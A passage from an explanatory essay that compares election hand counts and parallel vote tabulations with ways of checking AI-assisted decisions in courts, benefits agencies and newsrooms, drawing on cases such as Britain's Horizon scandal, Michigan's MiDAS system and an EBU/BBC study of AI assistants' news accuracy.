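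Those results are encouraging about well-run audits, but the participants were judging hypothetical elections, not a real one their candidate had just lost. The findings are also troubling because, if people care more about who runs an audit than about what it finds, a careless review by someone they trust may persuade them more than a careful one by someone they don't.

The case for hand counts is therefore stronger on accuracy than on trust. A count that corrects a wrong result is worth having even if it changes nobody's opinion of elections. Georgia might still persuade more people if both parties helped staff the audit boards, as they did in Glynn, Hall and Muscogee counties in 2020 with little conflict.

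### Demanding a count and refusing one

Demands for hand counts can do harm even when the original result is right. In Cochise County, Arizona, the Republican majority on the board of supervisors wanted to hand-count every ballot in November 2022, but a judge stopped them. The board then missed the legal deadline for certifying the county's results and certified them only after another judge ordered it to. In Georgia, the State Election Board voted less than seven weeks before the 2024 election to have poll workers in every precinct count the number of ballots by hand. Judge Robert McBurney blocked the rule because it came too late for counties to train poll workers.

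A losing candidate risks little by demanding another count. The new total will almost always differ slightly from the old one, and supporters can present the difference as evidence of fraud. The count also gives the losing side time to press officials not to certify the result.

But refusing access can also raise suspicion. When Fulton declined to copy its 2020 ballots, Garland Favorito, whose group VoterGA had sued for access, said that the county "obviously has something to hide." Venezuela's electoral council gave its critics much better reason to make that accusation by never releasing the results that could have supported its announcement.

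The difference is that people had already counted Fulton's paper ballots by hand and published the totals, while Venezuela's council had allowed no independent check. Refusing a first check leaves the public with only the official's word. A refusal can still look like concealment after three checks have shown the same winner, but it withholds much less.

Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding before an election which margins lead to a hand count, who runs it, who pays and when it must end. An official who follows such a rule isn't taking a side. Georgia's 2026 law does this for eight state offices but exempts the US Senate. If a Senate race there ended within a few hundred votes, the loser would have good reason to want a hand count, and state officials would have no such rule to cite, whether they agreed or refused.

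## Independent records and human re-decision in courts and agencies

Georgia could check its scanners in 2020 because voters had left paper ballots, people could read them, the state went through with a hand count, and officials were willing to act on it. A court or agency that uses AI could have the same kind of fallback if four things are true:

1. The institution keeps a record that its AI did not write.
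2. People can decide a case from that record without the AI.
3. Someone regularly does so.
4. What they find can overturn the AI's result.

All four are necessary. Complete files do not help an agency whose staff can no longer decide cases from them, and a reviewer's finding does not help a claimant if nobody has to act on it.

### How far courts and agencies use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Only 22.4% used AI weekly or daily, and a third let their staff use it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Legal research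 was the most common use. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the 390 who didn't reply had used AI in their work, at least 13% of the sample had.

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 because of AI-generated errors. Henry Wingate's order in a Mississippi case named people unconnected to the lawsuit and misquoted state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Julien Neals's decision in a New Jersey securities case attributed inaccurate quotes to the defendants. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity to draft the order, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT against his chambers' rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

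In both cases, lawyers for the parties found the mistakes. They could compare the ruling with the published law and their own filings, and had a strong reason to. The judges' staff had access to the same sources but did not make the comparison before the rulings went out. Wingate now wants printed copies of the cited cases attached to every final draft, according to Particle News' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*. This is a small analog fallback, because a reviewer with the printed case can check whether a quotation is in it, regardless of which tool found the case. But Wingate also replaced the faulty order on the public docket with a backdated correction, and measuring how often AI-assisted courts make mistakes requires the faulty versions too.

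The Government Accountability Office (2025), which audits the US government for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. The number has probably grown since. Many of these uses involve internal tools that don't affect anyone's case. Tools that flag fraud or screen claims matter more here, since a wrong result can cause someone to lose their income.

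### Records the AI did not write

Britain's Post Office is a clear example of an institution without an independent record. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches, and they had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 they kept those accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon software. A subpostmaster could count the cash in her safe by hand, but the figure she had to match came from Horizon. If a bug made that figure too high, she appeared to have lost or stolen the difference.

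Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. In those 39 cases, the prosecution had no independent evidence that any money was missing. The Post Office knew that Horizon had serious problems but kept insisting it was reliable. In effect, it left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred, which they could not do without the information it was withholding. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon worked, although the conviction itself rested on that assumption. The other three appeals failed because those prosecutions did not depend on Horizon.

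The law made this easier. English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it had not. In 2019, a High Court judge found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Horizon's data therefore failed both requirements for a last-resort record, since the suspect system had made it and could alter it unnoticed. A public inquiry concluded that the Post Office's bosses had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

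The Court of Appeal's *White & Cameron* (2022) defines a "Horizon case" as one with no evidence of the shortfall except the balance Horizon showed. Agencies could apply the same test to an AI-assisted decision by checking whether the evidence other than the AI's output supports the result.

Independent evidence need not be on paper. A printout of Horizon's balance would have repeated the error on the screen, while a bank's electronic record of deposits might have exposed it. A court's independent records are the exhibits, the parties' filings and the sound recording of the hearing. A benefits agency's are the claimant's letters, the employer's payslips and recordings of phone calls.

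AI summaries and transcripts become dangerous when they replace independent records. The AP reported in 2024 that Nabla, whose AI transcribes medical appointments, erased the original audio for data safety reasons, so nobody could check the transcript against what the patient had said. A court that erased its hearing recordings would have no independent way to check its transcripts, just as Georgia had none to check the results from its paperless voting machines.

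Lawsuits have some natural protection because each side keeps copies of what both have filed. Sealed documents that only a judge and prosecutors have seen, such as search warrant applications, lack this protection.

### Courts that went back to paper

US federal courts have twice returned to paper for sensitive filings to stop hackers from reading them. In January 2021, after the SolarWinds breach of government computers, the courts said they would accept highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and would keep them on a stand-alone computer. Most sealed filings could stay in the ordinary online system, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021).

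In August 2025 the judiciary announced further attacks on the same system (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System*, 2025). At least 14 district courts changed their rules that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025). The Eastern District of Virginia, which handles many national security cases, required paper for every sealed document. Maryland's federal court required it for sealed documents in criminal cases, according to the Defender Services Office (2025), which supports federal public defenders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* points out that each district had to act on its own and that it was unclear whether the new rules protected sealed records already in the system.

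The change did not last long. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that in late September more than 20 courts announced that lawyers could file sealed documents electronically but that nobody could view them online, and that Maryland dropped its paper rule. The Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice Regarding Recent Cyber Attacks and the Court's Response* (2025) also ended that court's temporary procedures and described the placeholder file that would appear online instead of each sealed document.

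These orders show that courts can switch to paper within days. No court used paper to check for errors, so the orders provide little evidence of whether such a check would work. If a hacker had altered a filing instead of reading it, a court could have discovered the change only by comparing the electronic version with a paper original or a party's copy.

Kansas courts went without their software for much longer. After a cyberattack on 12 October 2023, district courts in 104 counties accepted filings only on paper or by fax until early January. People delivered documents in person or by mail and paid with cash, checks or money orders, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch announces plan* (2023). The courts stayed open, and the Kansas Judicial Branch directed lawyers who had never filed on paper to instructions and forms in *Supreme Court says state courts will stay open*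 (2023). Clerks needed until May 2024 to enter the backlog. The state's chief justice said full recovery would cost $2.6 million, according to KSHB, a Kansas City television station.

Paper filing let Kansas courts accept new cases, but the system they used to process existing cases was offline. A court that wants to keep deciding cases during an outage needs copies of its pending files somewhere else. Johnson County, the only county that did not switch to paper, ran a separate case system. It was due to join the shared system in 2024, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*. Once it has joined, a similar attack could stop the courts in all 105 counties.

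### Whether people can still decide without the AI

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of factories and power stations automate what they can and leave operators to watch the equipment and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and their skills fade without practice, so operators have to step in when the situation is unusual and their own skill is at its lowest. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her time still relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. She suggested that operators run the equipment by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator.

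An agency could run into the same problem. Its senior caseworkers learned to decide claims before the agency adopted AI, but their successors may have only approved drafts written by AI.

People also tend to follow a machine's answer once they see it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Many of these radiologists could evidently grade a scan, but their judgement was a poor check once they had seen the wrong answer.

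The evidence is less certain on whether people get worse at working without AI. Both main studies concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the Polish study, by Budzyń and others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian one.

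| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, before, during and after AI use |
| When doctors worked without AI the second time | While using AI on other patients | After the AI had been taken away |
| What the study measured | Share of patients with at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) found | Share with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more found |
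| Before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

The Polish study compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after, so something else may have changed in between. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, but doctors find more adenomas in men, so this should have raised the later detection rate. More seriously, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. They may have hurried through the unaided examinations without having lost any skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

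In Norway, neither group's detection rate changed significantly after the AI was removed, and some doctors' rates rose while others' fell. The trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

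If that explanation is right, the two studies apply to different kinds of fallback. Staff who lose their AI for months, as Kansas lost its court software, may return to their earlier level of performance. Staff who use AI all week and re-decide a few cases without it on Friday are more like the Polish doctors, who worked unaided when their unaided skills were weakest. Neither study involved legal work, which depends more on reading than on spotting things in a moving image, so I would treat both as reasons to measure unaided performance, not as estimates of it.

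### Re-deciding a random sample

An agency can get that measurement from blind re-decision, in which a person decides a case afresh without seeing what the automated system concluded. It could work like this:

1. The agency publishes a complete list of decided cases, identified by number only, and then rolls dice in public to choose a random sample. The list has to include cases in which the AI found nothing wrong.
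2. A reviewer receives the independent record of each sampled case, without the AI's score, summary, highlighting or draft.
3. She writes down her decision and reasons. Only then does anyone compare them with the original.
4. If they differ, a second reviewer, who also has not seen the AI's output, decides the case. A panel settles any remaining dispute.
5. The agency corrects the wrong decisions. A rule made in advance says how many errors trigger a wider review.

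The sample can be fairly small. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the chance that 149 random cases include none of them is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%, and the chance is lower at higher error rates. An agency that finds no errors in 149 cases can therefore reject an error rate of 2% or more at the 5% significance level. A sample of 148 would be slightly too small. As with ballots, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions.

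A clean sample can leave many wrong decisions undetected. If an agency decides 100,000 cases a year with a 1.9% error rate, it makes 1,900 wrong decisions, and there is still about a 6% chance that a sample of 149 cases will include none of them. If reviewers overlook half of the errors, 149 clean cases rule out only a 4% error rate, and ruling out 2% takes 299. Errors may also be concentrated in one group, such as claimants who write in Spanish. Ruling out a 2% error rate for that group takes 149 clean cases from it.

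An agency that finds one error cannot keep sampling until the results look acceptable. A fixed sample of 236 cases with at most one error also rejects a 2% error rate. But if officials start with 149 cases and, after finding one error, accept the system if another 87 cases have none, the chance of passing a system that is wrong 2% of the time rises to about 7.5%. They should set the sampling rule before they begin or use a sequential method like those for risk-limiting audits.

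A sample from January gives no information about a model installed in March, so the agency needs a new sample after every significant change. Regular sampling would also give caseworkers the hands-on practice Bainbridge recommended, so that none of them has to decide a case without AI for the first time on the day it fails.

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, already re-decides cases on a large scale. Every month, states pick a random sample of cases, and reviewers interview the households and check their income against other sources. Federal staff repeat some of the reviews. By this measure, overpayments and underpayments together came to 10.93% of benefits paid in fiscal 2024. The reviews aren't blind, since reviewers can see the original decision. States with high error rates can also face financial penalties, which gives them a reason to hide errors. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's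 inspector general found that some states had been using the reviews to do so, and the government published no national rate for that year or the next. Several states later paid to settle claims that they had manipulated their figures. The federal re-reviews had not stopped this, so the people who choose and re-decide the sample should not work for managers whom the results could embarrass.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

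MiDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, shows how much even a tiny sample could have found. It compared claimants' weekly earnings reports with employers' quarterly ones. Where it lacked weekly figures, it spread the quarter's pay evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden March wages. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer opened. If she did not reply within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

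The agency later had staff review 22,427 findings that MiDAS made by itself between 2013 and 2015, and they reversed about 93%. In another group of cases, where staff had been involved in the original decision, the reviewers reversed 44%. The second figure is more worrying for anyone who thinks human involvement is enough. Some of those employees were presumably looking at the same mistaken comparison that MiDAS had made.

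With an error rate of 93%, the chance that three random cases would all be right is about one in 2,900. An employee who had called three claimants and their employers in the first week would almost certainly have found the problem. She would have needed the employers' weekly pay records, because the MiDAS file contained the evenly spread wages that caused the mistake, and even a blind review of that file would have repeated it.

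Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. By August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Cases that have no single correct count

Ballots are rarely unclear, but legal cases often are, and careful people decide them differently. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same 20 files and asked what sentences they would impose. For one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

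If two competent reviewers disagree on 10% of an agency's cases, a reviewer would disagree with even an excellent AI about 15 times in a sample of 149, and a sample without disagreements would be practically impossible. The agency could have two people decide each case and see whether the AI disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other. But it would need about 3,800 cases for each comparison to reliably tell a 12% disagreement rate from a 10% one.

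The sample of 149 is therefore suited to clear errors that any competent reviewer would accept once someone pointed them out, such as citing a precedent that does not exist or assigning wages to the wrong week. MiDAS, Horizon and the two withdrawn rulings all failed in this way, so the test would cover many of the failures so far. It would not show whether an AI is too strict with asylum seekers whose stories are hard to verify.

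Errors in elections also cancel out in a way that errors in cases do not. Georgia's 2020 hand count identified the right winner despite thousands of misrecorded votes. If an agency wrongly refuses one claimant and wrongly pays another, its average may look fine, but it has still decided both cases wrongly. A good sample can show that a system works well enough to keep, but a person whose case was not sampled still needs a way to appeal.

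Benefit reviews are also more secret than hand counts. Rival parties can watch a hand count because ballots carry no names, but outsiders usually cannot read benefit files, so they have to trust the reviewers more. Officials could let claimants' lawyers sit on the panel that settles disputes, or publish the decisions with the names removed.

A judge's ruling is binding unless a higher court overturns it, so judges would rightly object to an office that re-decided their cases. Courts could still check samples of the AI's part of the work, for example by having a clerk write a research memo without the AI or compare its transcript with the recording of the hearing.

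### The case against human reviewers

Some researchers doubt that people are good at judging machines' decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that, compared with New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they did so. People are also slow, and a claimant waiting for money may prefer a quick answer that is usually right.

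These are good reasons not to let the reviewer's answer automatically override the AI's. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of cases and a blind reviewer on 10%. Among 149 cases, the AI would make about three mistakes and the reviewer about 15. If the agency replaced the AI's decision whenever the two disagreed, it would correct about three errors and introduce about 15. If it instead sends the roughly 18 disagreements to a second reviewer and a panel, it has a good chance of finding the AI's three mistakes, as long as the second reviewer and panel check the independent record.

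The bail studies concern predictions that later events can test, such as whether a defendant returns to court. Whether a claimant hid her wages is a question about the past, and the evidence is in her employer's files. An algorithm that lacks the right record has no special advantage in answering it. Reviewing a sample of cases need not delay any of them, since the review can happen after the decision. If each case takes three hours and two people review it, 149 cases take 894 hours, roughly half a year's work for one employee. That is a small amount of work for an agency that decides 100,000 cases, but it would burden a county office that decides 500.

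An agency could avoid even this cost by having a second AI model re-decide the cases, but AI models make many of the same errors.

### Who can overturn the result

Three sets of rules give people some right to human judgement, but none requires anyone to decide a case without seeing the AI's answer.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects | When a contract or consent is the basis for the decision, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result |
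| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk systems, including many used by judges and benefits agencies | People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| Memorandum M-25-21 of the US Office of Management and Budget (April 2025) | Federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, which is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people | Testing, monitoring, trained human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal |

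Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency can avoid it by having an employee take a real part in each decision. It is hard for a claimant to prove that the employee merely clicked "approve." The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 also allows governments to authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards. Britain changed its version in 2025 to permit such decisions more widely, though people can still ask for a human to intervene.

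Article 14 is the only one of the three that names automation bias, and it requires systems to enable their overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, and it might not have helped Dratsch's radiologists. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, the article also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both see the proposed match, however, so they can share the same bias.

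These duties are also not yet in force. They were originally due to apply under the AI Act from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like those in courts and benefits offices, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The American memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. It requires periodic human review of how a system performs. Blind re-decision would meet this requirement, but so could a much weaker review. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, such as Michigan's, or federal courts, which have their own interim guidance that staff should verify AI output.

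A right to appeal protects people only if they use it. Michigan's claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many did not know about the finding until the state took their wages. Blind re-decision does not depend on anyone complaining, but it works as a last resort only if errors in the sample lead to action on the cases outside it, just as a risk-limiting audit can lead to a full count. An agency could commit in advance to suspending the system and reviewing every similar decision if the errors exceed a set number. Without that commitment, reviewers would correct a few files and leave the errors in other cases uncorrected.

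A full review also needs records. By the time Britain accepted that Horizon was at fault, many of the prosecutions were more than 15 years old, and courts often had no independent records left from which to work out what a branch had really held. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions at once, without any court reviewing the individual cases. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money.

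## Independent evidence in news reporting

Reporters check a claim against evidence that does not come from the person who made it. Journalism's closest equivalents to paper ballots are eyewitnesses, original documents, unedited recordings and printed archives. A reporter at the scene can collect this evidence or witness the event herself. But news has no equivalent of a ballot manifest that lists every witness and recording, so a newsroom that has found three of them cannot tell whether a fourth would have contradicted them.

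Election results are an exception. Every polling place produces a figure and outsiders know how many polling places there are, so news organisations and citizen groups can compile their own counts.

### The Associated Press vote count

No national body in the United States collects results on election night, so the Associated Press (AP) does, according to its *It's election season again* (2026). About 4,000 people go to the county and town offices where officials are counting. They phone the totals in to about 800 others, who type them into AP's system, according to AP's *Explaining Election Day*. The call takers ask about local problems and question totals that look suspect. AP also uses state and county websites, and it may update its figures 21,000 times an hour. Its analysts estimate how many ballots remain and where they are, and they declare a winner once no trailing candidate can catch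 up.

A separate vote count was useful in the 2000 presidential election. The television networks shared one service for exit polls and vote figures, and its Florida total included an error from Volusia County, where a faulty memory card had subtracted about 16,000 votes from Al Gore's total. The networks declared within minutes of each other that George W. Bush had won the state, and they later had to withdraw the call. Cheddar notes that AP, which kept its own count, did not call the race.

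The networks have since moved towards AP's figures. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC used to get their election data from Edison Research, but the main networks switched to AP for the 2026 and 2028 elections (TheWrap, *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections*, 2025). NPR also passes AP's calls on to hundreds of member stations (NPR, 2026). The networks and AP were split between two competing voter surveys in 2024 (Poynter, 2024), but in November 2025 they all used the poll run by SSRS, which had bought Edison (SSRS, 2025).

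AP's caution in 2000 is a good reason to choose its count. But when five networks report the same total now, they are all using that one count, so a mistake in it would appear on all five. Decision Desk HQ, which NewsNation used in 2024, still offers a rival set of results.

AP's count also depends on the officials' count. AP said that 99.9% of its 2020 race calls were right, according to ABC News (2024), but a call counts as right if it matches the official winner. If a county's scanners had reported the wrong winner, AP would have reported the same one, and its call would have counted as correct.

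### Parallel vote tabulation

Citizen observers in many countries check the official result with a parallel vote tabulation, also known as a quick count. They send trained observers to a random, nationally representative sample of polling stations. Each observer watches the voting and the count, then copies down the result that officials announce and post. Statisticians use the sample to estimate the national result, with a margin of error. If the official result falls outside that margin, someone has probably changed the figures between the polling stations and the national total. A well-chosen sample requires far fewer tally sheets than a full collection, which Venezuela's opposition attempted in 2024.

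The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of faith-based organisations, sent observers to 1,500 of the 13,529 polling stations in Zambia's presidential election of 13 August 2026 and received results from 1,491 of them (CCMG, 2026).

| | Observers' estimate | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% ± 0.6 | 57.2% |
| Hakainde Hichilema, the president | 56.0% ± 1.7 | 60.5% |
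| Brian Mundubile, his main rival | 42.3% ± 1.7 | 37.9% |

The sampled stations had about 964,000 registered voters, so at average turnout the observers copied down roughly half a million votes. If those votes had been a random sample of individual ballots, the margin of error would have been about 0.14 points, not 1.7. But people at the same polling station tend to vote alike, so each extra ballot from a station adds little information.

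All three official figures fall outside the estimates. CCMG traced the gap to 30 of the 226 constituencies, where official turnout was more than 10 points above the highest plausible figure. Turnout in those 30 had risen by an average of 6 points since 2021, while in the other 196 it had fallen by 15 points. CCMG concluded that someone had added votes for Hichilema's party. Nationally, the difference in turnout amounts to about 330,000 votes. Hichilema's official lead was about 1.1 million, so he would have won without them, as CCMG also said.

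Observers obtained the tally centres' records for four constituencies and compared them with the results officials had announced at 24 sampled polling stations. The figures matched exactly for 13 stations. For ten others, the tally centres' records showed an average of 178 more votes for Hichilema's party than officials had announced, while the other candidates' figures hardly changed. For the remaining station, the records showed ten more votes for Mundubile.

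In Mongu Central, the figures from all nine sampled stations matched, but official turnout was 90%, compared with an estimated 56%. If the estimate is right, the extra votes came from stations where CCMG had no observer. Anyone adding votes could have seen which stations had observers and avoided them, but the additions would still have shown up in the constituency's total.

The observers' copies also protected against theft. The European Union's observation mission (EU EOM) reported that an armed group took almost all the polling-station result forms from one tally centre in Lusaka on 15 August.

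CCMG could not change the result, and no court examined it. The authorities closed the courts on 24 August, the day before the deadline for challenges. Linda Kasonde, a human rights lawyer, emailed her petition to the chief justice, but officials then said no petition had arrived in time, according to allAfrica's *How Zambia Defeated an Election Petition Without Ever Arguing the Case* (2026), which relies partly on her account.

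The method can also support an official result. In an election in Osun State, Nigeria, the same month, Yiaga Africa received reports from 289 of 300 sampled polling units and estimated the winning party's share at 50.3–54.0%. The official figure fell within that range, according to The Guardian Nigeria. Yiaga said the match showed only that officials had added up the polling units' results accurately, and Yiaga also raised concerns about vote buying (allAfrica's *INEC Results Fall Within Independent Projections* (2026)).

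AP's reporters and citizen observers start from the officials' first count and do not read the ballots themselves, so they can catch only errors made after that count.

| What goes wrong | AP's count | Parallel vote tabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners or officials miscount the ballots | Has the same error | Has the same error |
| Someone puts fake ballots in the box before the count | Includes them | Includes them at any sampled station |
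| A county forgets to upload a memory card | Usually has the same error | Shows it only if the missing votes exceed the margin of error |
| Someone changes the totals after local officials report them | Shows the difference | Shows it if the change exceeds the margin of error |

### How often AI assistants misreport the news

Many readers now get this kind of evidence through AI. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey covering 48 countries found that 7% of people got news from AI assistants every week, including 15% of those under 25. In BBC research published that year, just over a third of UK adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. A Reuters Institute survey in late 2024 found that 56% of UK journalists used AI at work at least once a week.

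The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four free AI assistants in May and June 2025. Broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, and told it to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of significant problem.

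| Assistant | Any kind | Facts | Sources | Direct quotes, where used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 20% |

Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors but was by far the worst at sourcing. It often cited nothing, or cited pages that did not support its answer. Even if such an answer is correct, a reader who doubts it has no source to check it against, just as a correct count from a paperless voting machine can't be checked against paper ballots.

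These rates are out of date for current assistants. The ChatGPT and Gemini versions in the study ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. In the BBC's evaluations, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37%. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for readers, so they had some interest in finding faults. However, their project teams rechecked the serious problems that journalists reported but not, as far as the published method shows, the answers that journalists had passed. That would remove false alarms but leave missed errors in place.

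### Many reports from one source

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told broadcasters that he was still pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Only Perplexity was not reported to have made this error. A reader who compared the other three could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

News outlets can create the same illusion without AI. Suppose an editor thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and a careful reporter would confirm it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. One confirmation makes the odds 9 to 1 that the rumour is true. If three reporters working separately all confirm it, the odds rise to 729 to 1. If two of the three rewrite the first one's story, readers still see three headlines, but the odds remain 9 to 1.

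An assistant can make this worse by turning a common paraphrase into a direct quote. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the US tariffs a "stupid trade war." According to Radio-Canada's reviewer, he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," but several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Searching for more articles would have seemed to support the false quote, but anyone could have checked it against a recording of the speech.

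Editors should count original sources, not articles. If ten stories about a death toll all cite the same official, they are one piece of evidence. A reporter who calls a hospital adds a second.

### Signed images and preserved originals

One remedy is to attach evidence of origin to digital files. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed a standard for this called C2PA. A camera that follows it computes a digital fingerprint of each picture, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with a secret key. Editing programs that follow the standard add a signed record of each change. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the signature was made with a trusted key. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the check fails.

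A camera's digital signature works well against secret tampering with the file after it leaves the camera, and software can check the signatures on millions of pictures. But a signature proves only that whoever controlled the key signed that file. A camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. A missing signature proves little, because most cameras don't add one and many websites remove it.

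The signing software can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera would sign a picture taken elsewhere if he loaded the file through the multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. A signed image is software-dependent by Rivest and Wack's test for voting systems, since faulty or stolen signing tools can produce a false picture that passes every signature check. Somebody has to compare the picture with other evidence to find the fault.

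The other remedy is to keep the originals and stay in touch with people who can vouch for them. A photographer can keep the unedited file and the frames taken just before and after it. She can say where she stood and name others who were there. If a forger stole her camera's key, the other photographers at the event and the people in the picture could still contradict the forgery.

Originals have weaknesses too. Witnesses misremember, lie or die, and reporters often cannot reveal who a source was. Someone with access could replace an unedited file. Signatures help with that, and a newspaper could also publish a fingerprint of the day's recordings and photographs in its paper edition, much as Georgia posts one for its vote subtotals. Nobody could then change the archive unnoticed without also changing every printed copy. Signatures and originals are best used together, with signatures for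 routine checks and originals for disputed pictures.

### The cost of original reporting

A newsroom that uses AI could also test its work by blind re-decision, in which a checker works out the main names, figures and quotes of randomly chosen stories from the reporter's notes, documents and recordings, without seeing the stories themselves. Checking 149 stories, the sample size suggested for benefit decisions, would take 298 hours at an assumed two hours each, or about a month's work for two people.

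A national broadcaster could spare the staff for that, but a local paper with five reporters could not. The check also requires notes and recordings, so it does not work for stories the newsroom rewrote from another outlet or a press release.

The strongest objection to relying on originals is that they are expensive to collect. AP needs nearly 5,000 people to collect and enter figures that officials release for free. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, and many county meetings and trials now take place with no reporter in the room. AI assistants may speed up the decline by answering questions that used to send readers to news sites. The EBU and BBC report that 25–30% fewer readers now reach the Financial Times from search.

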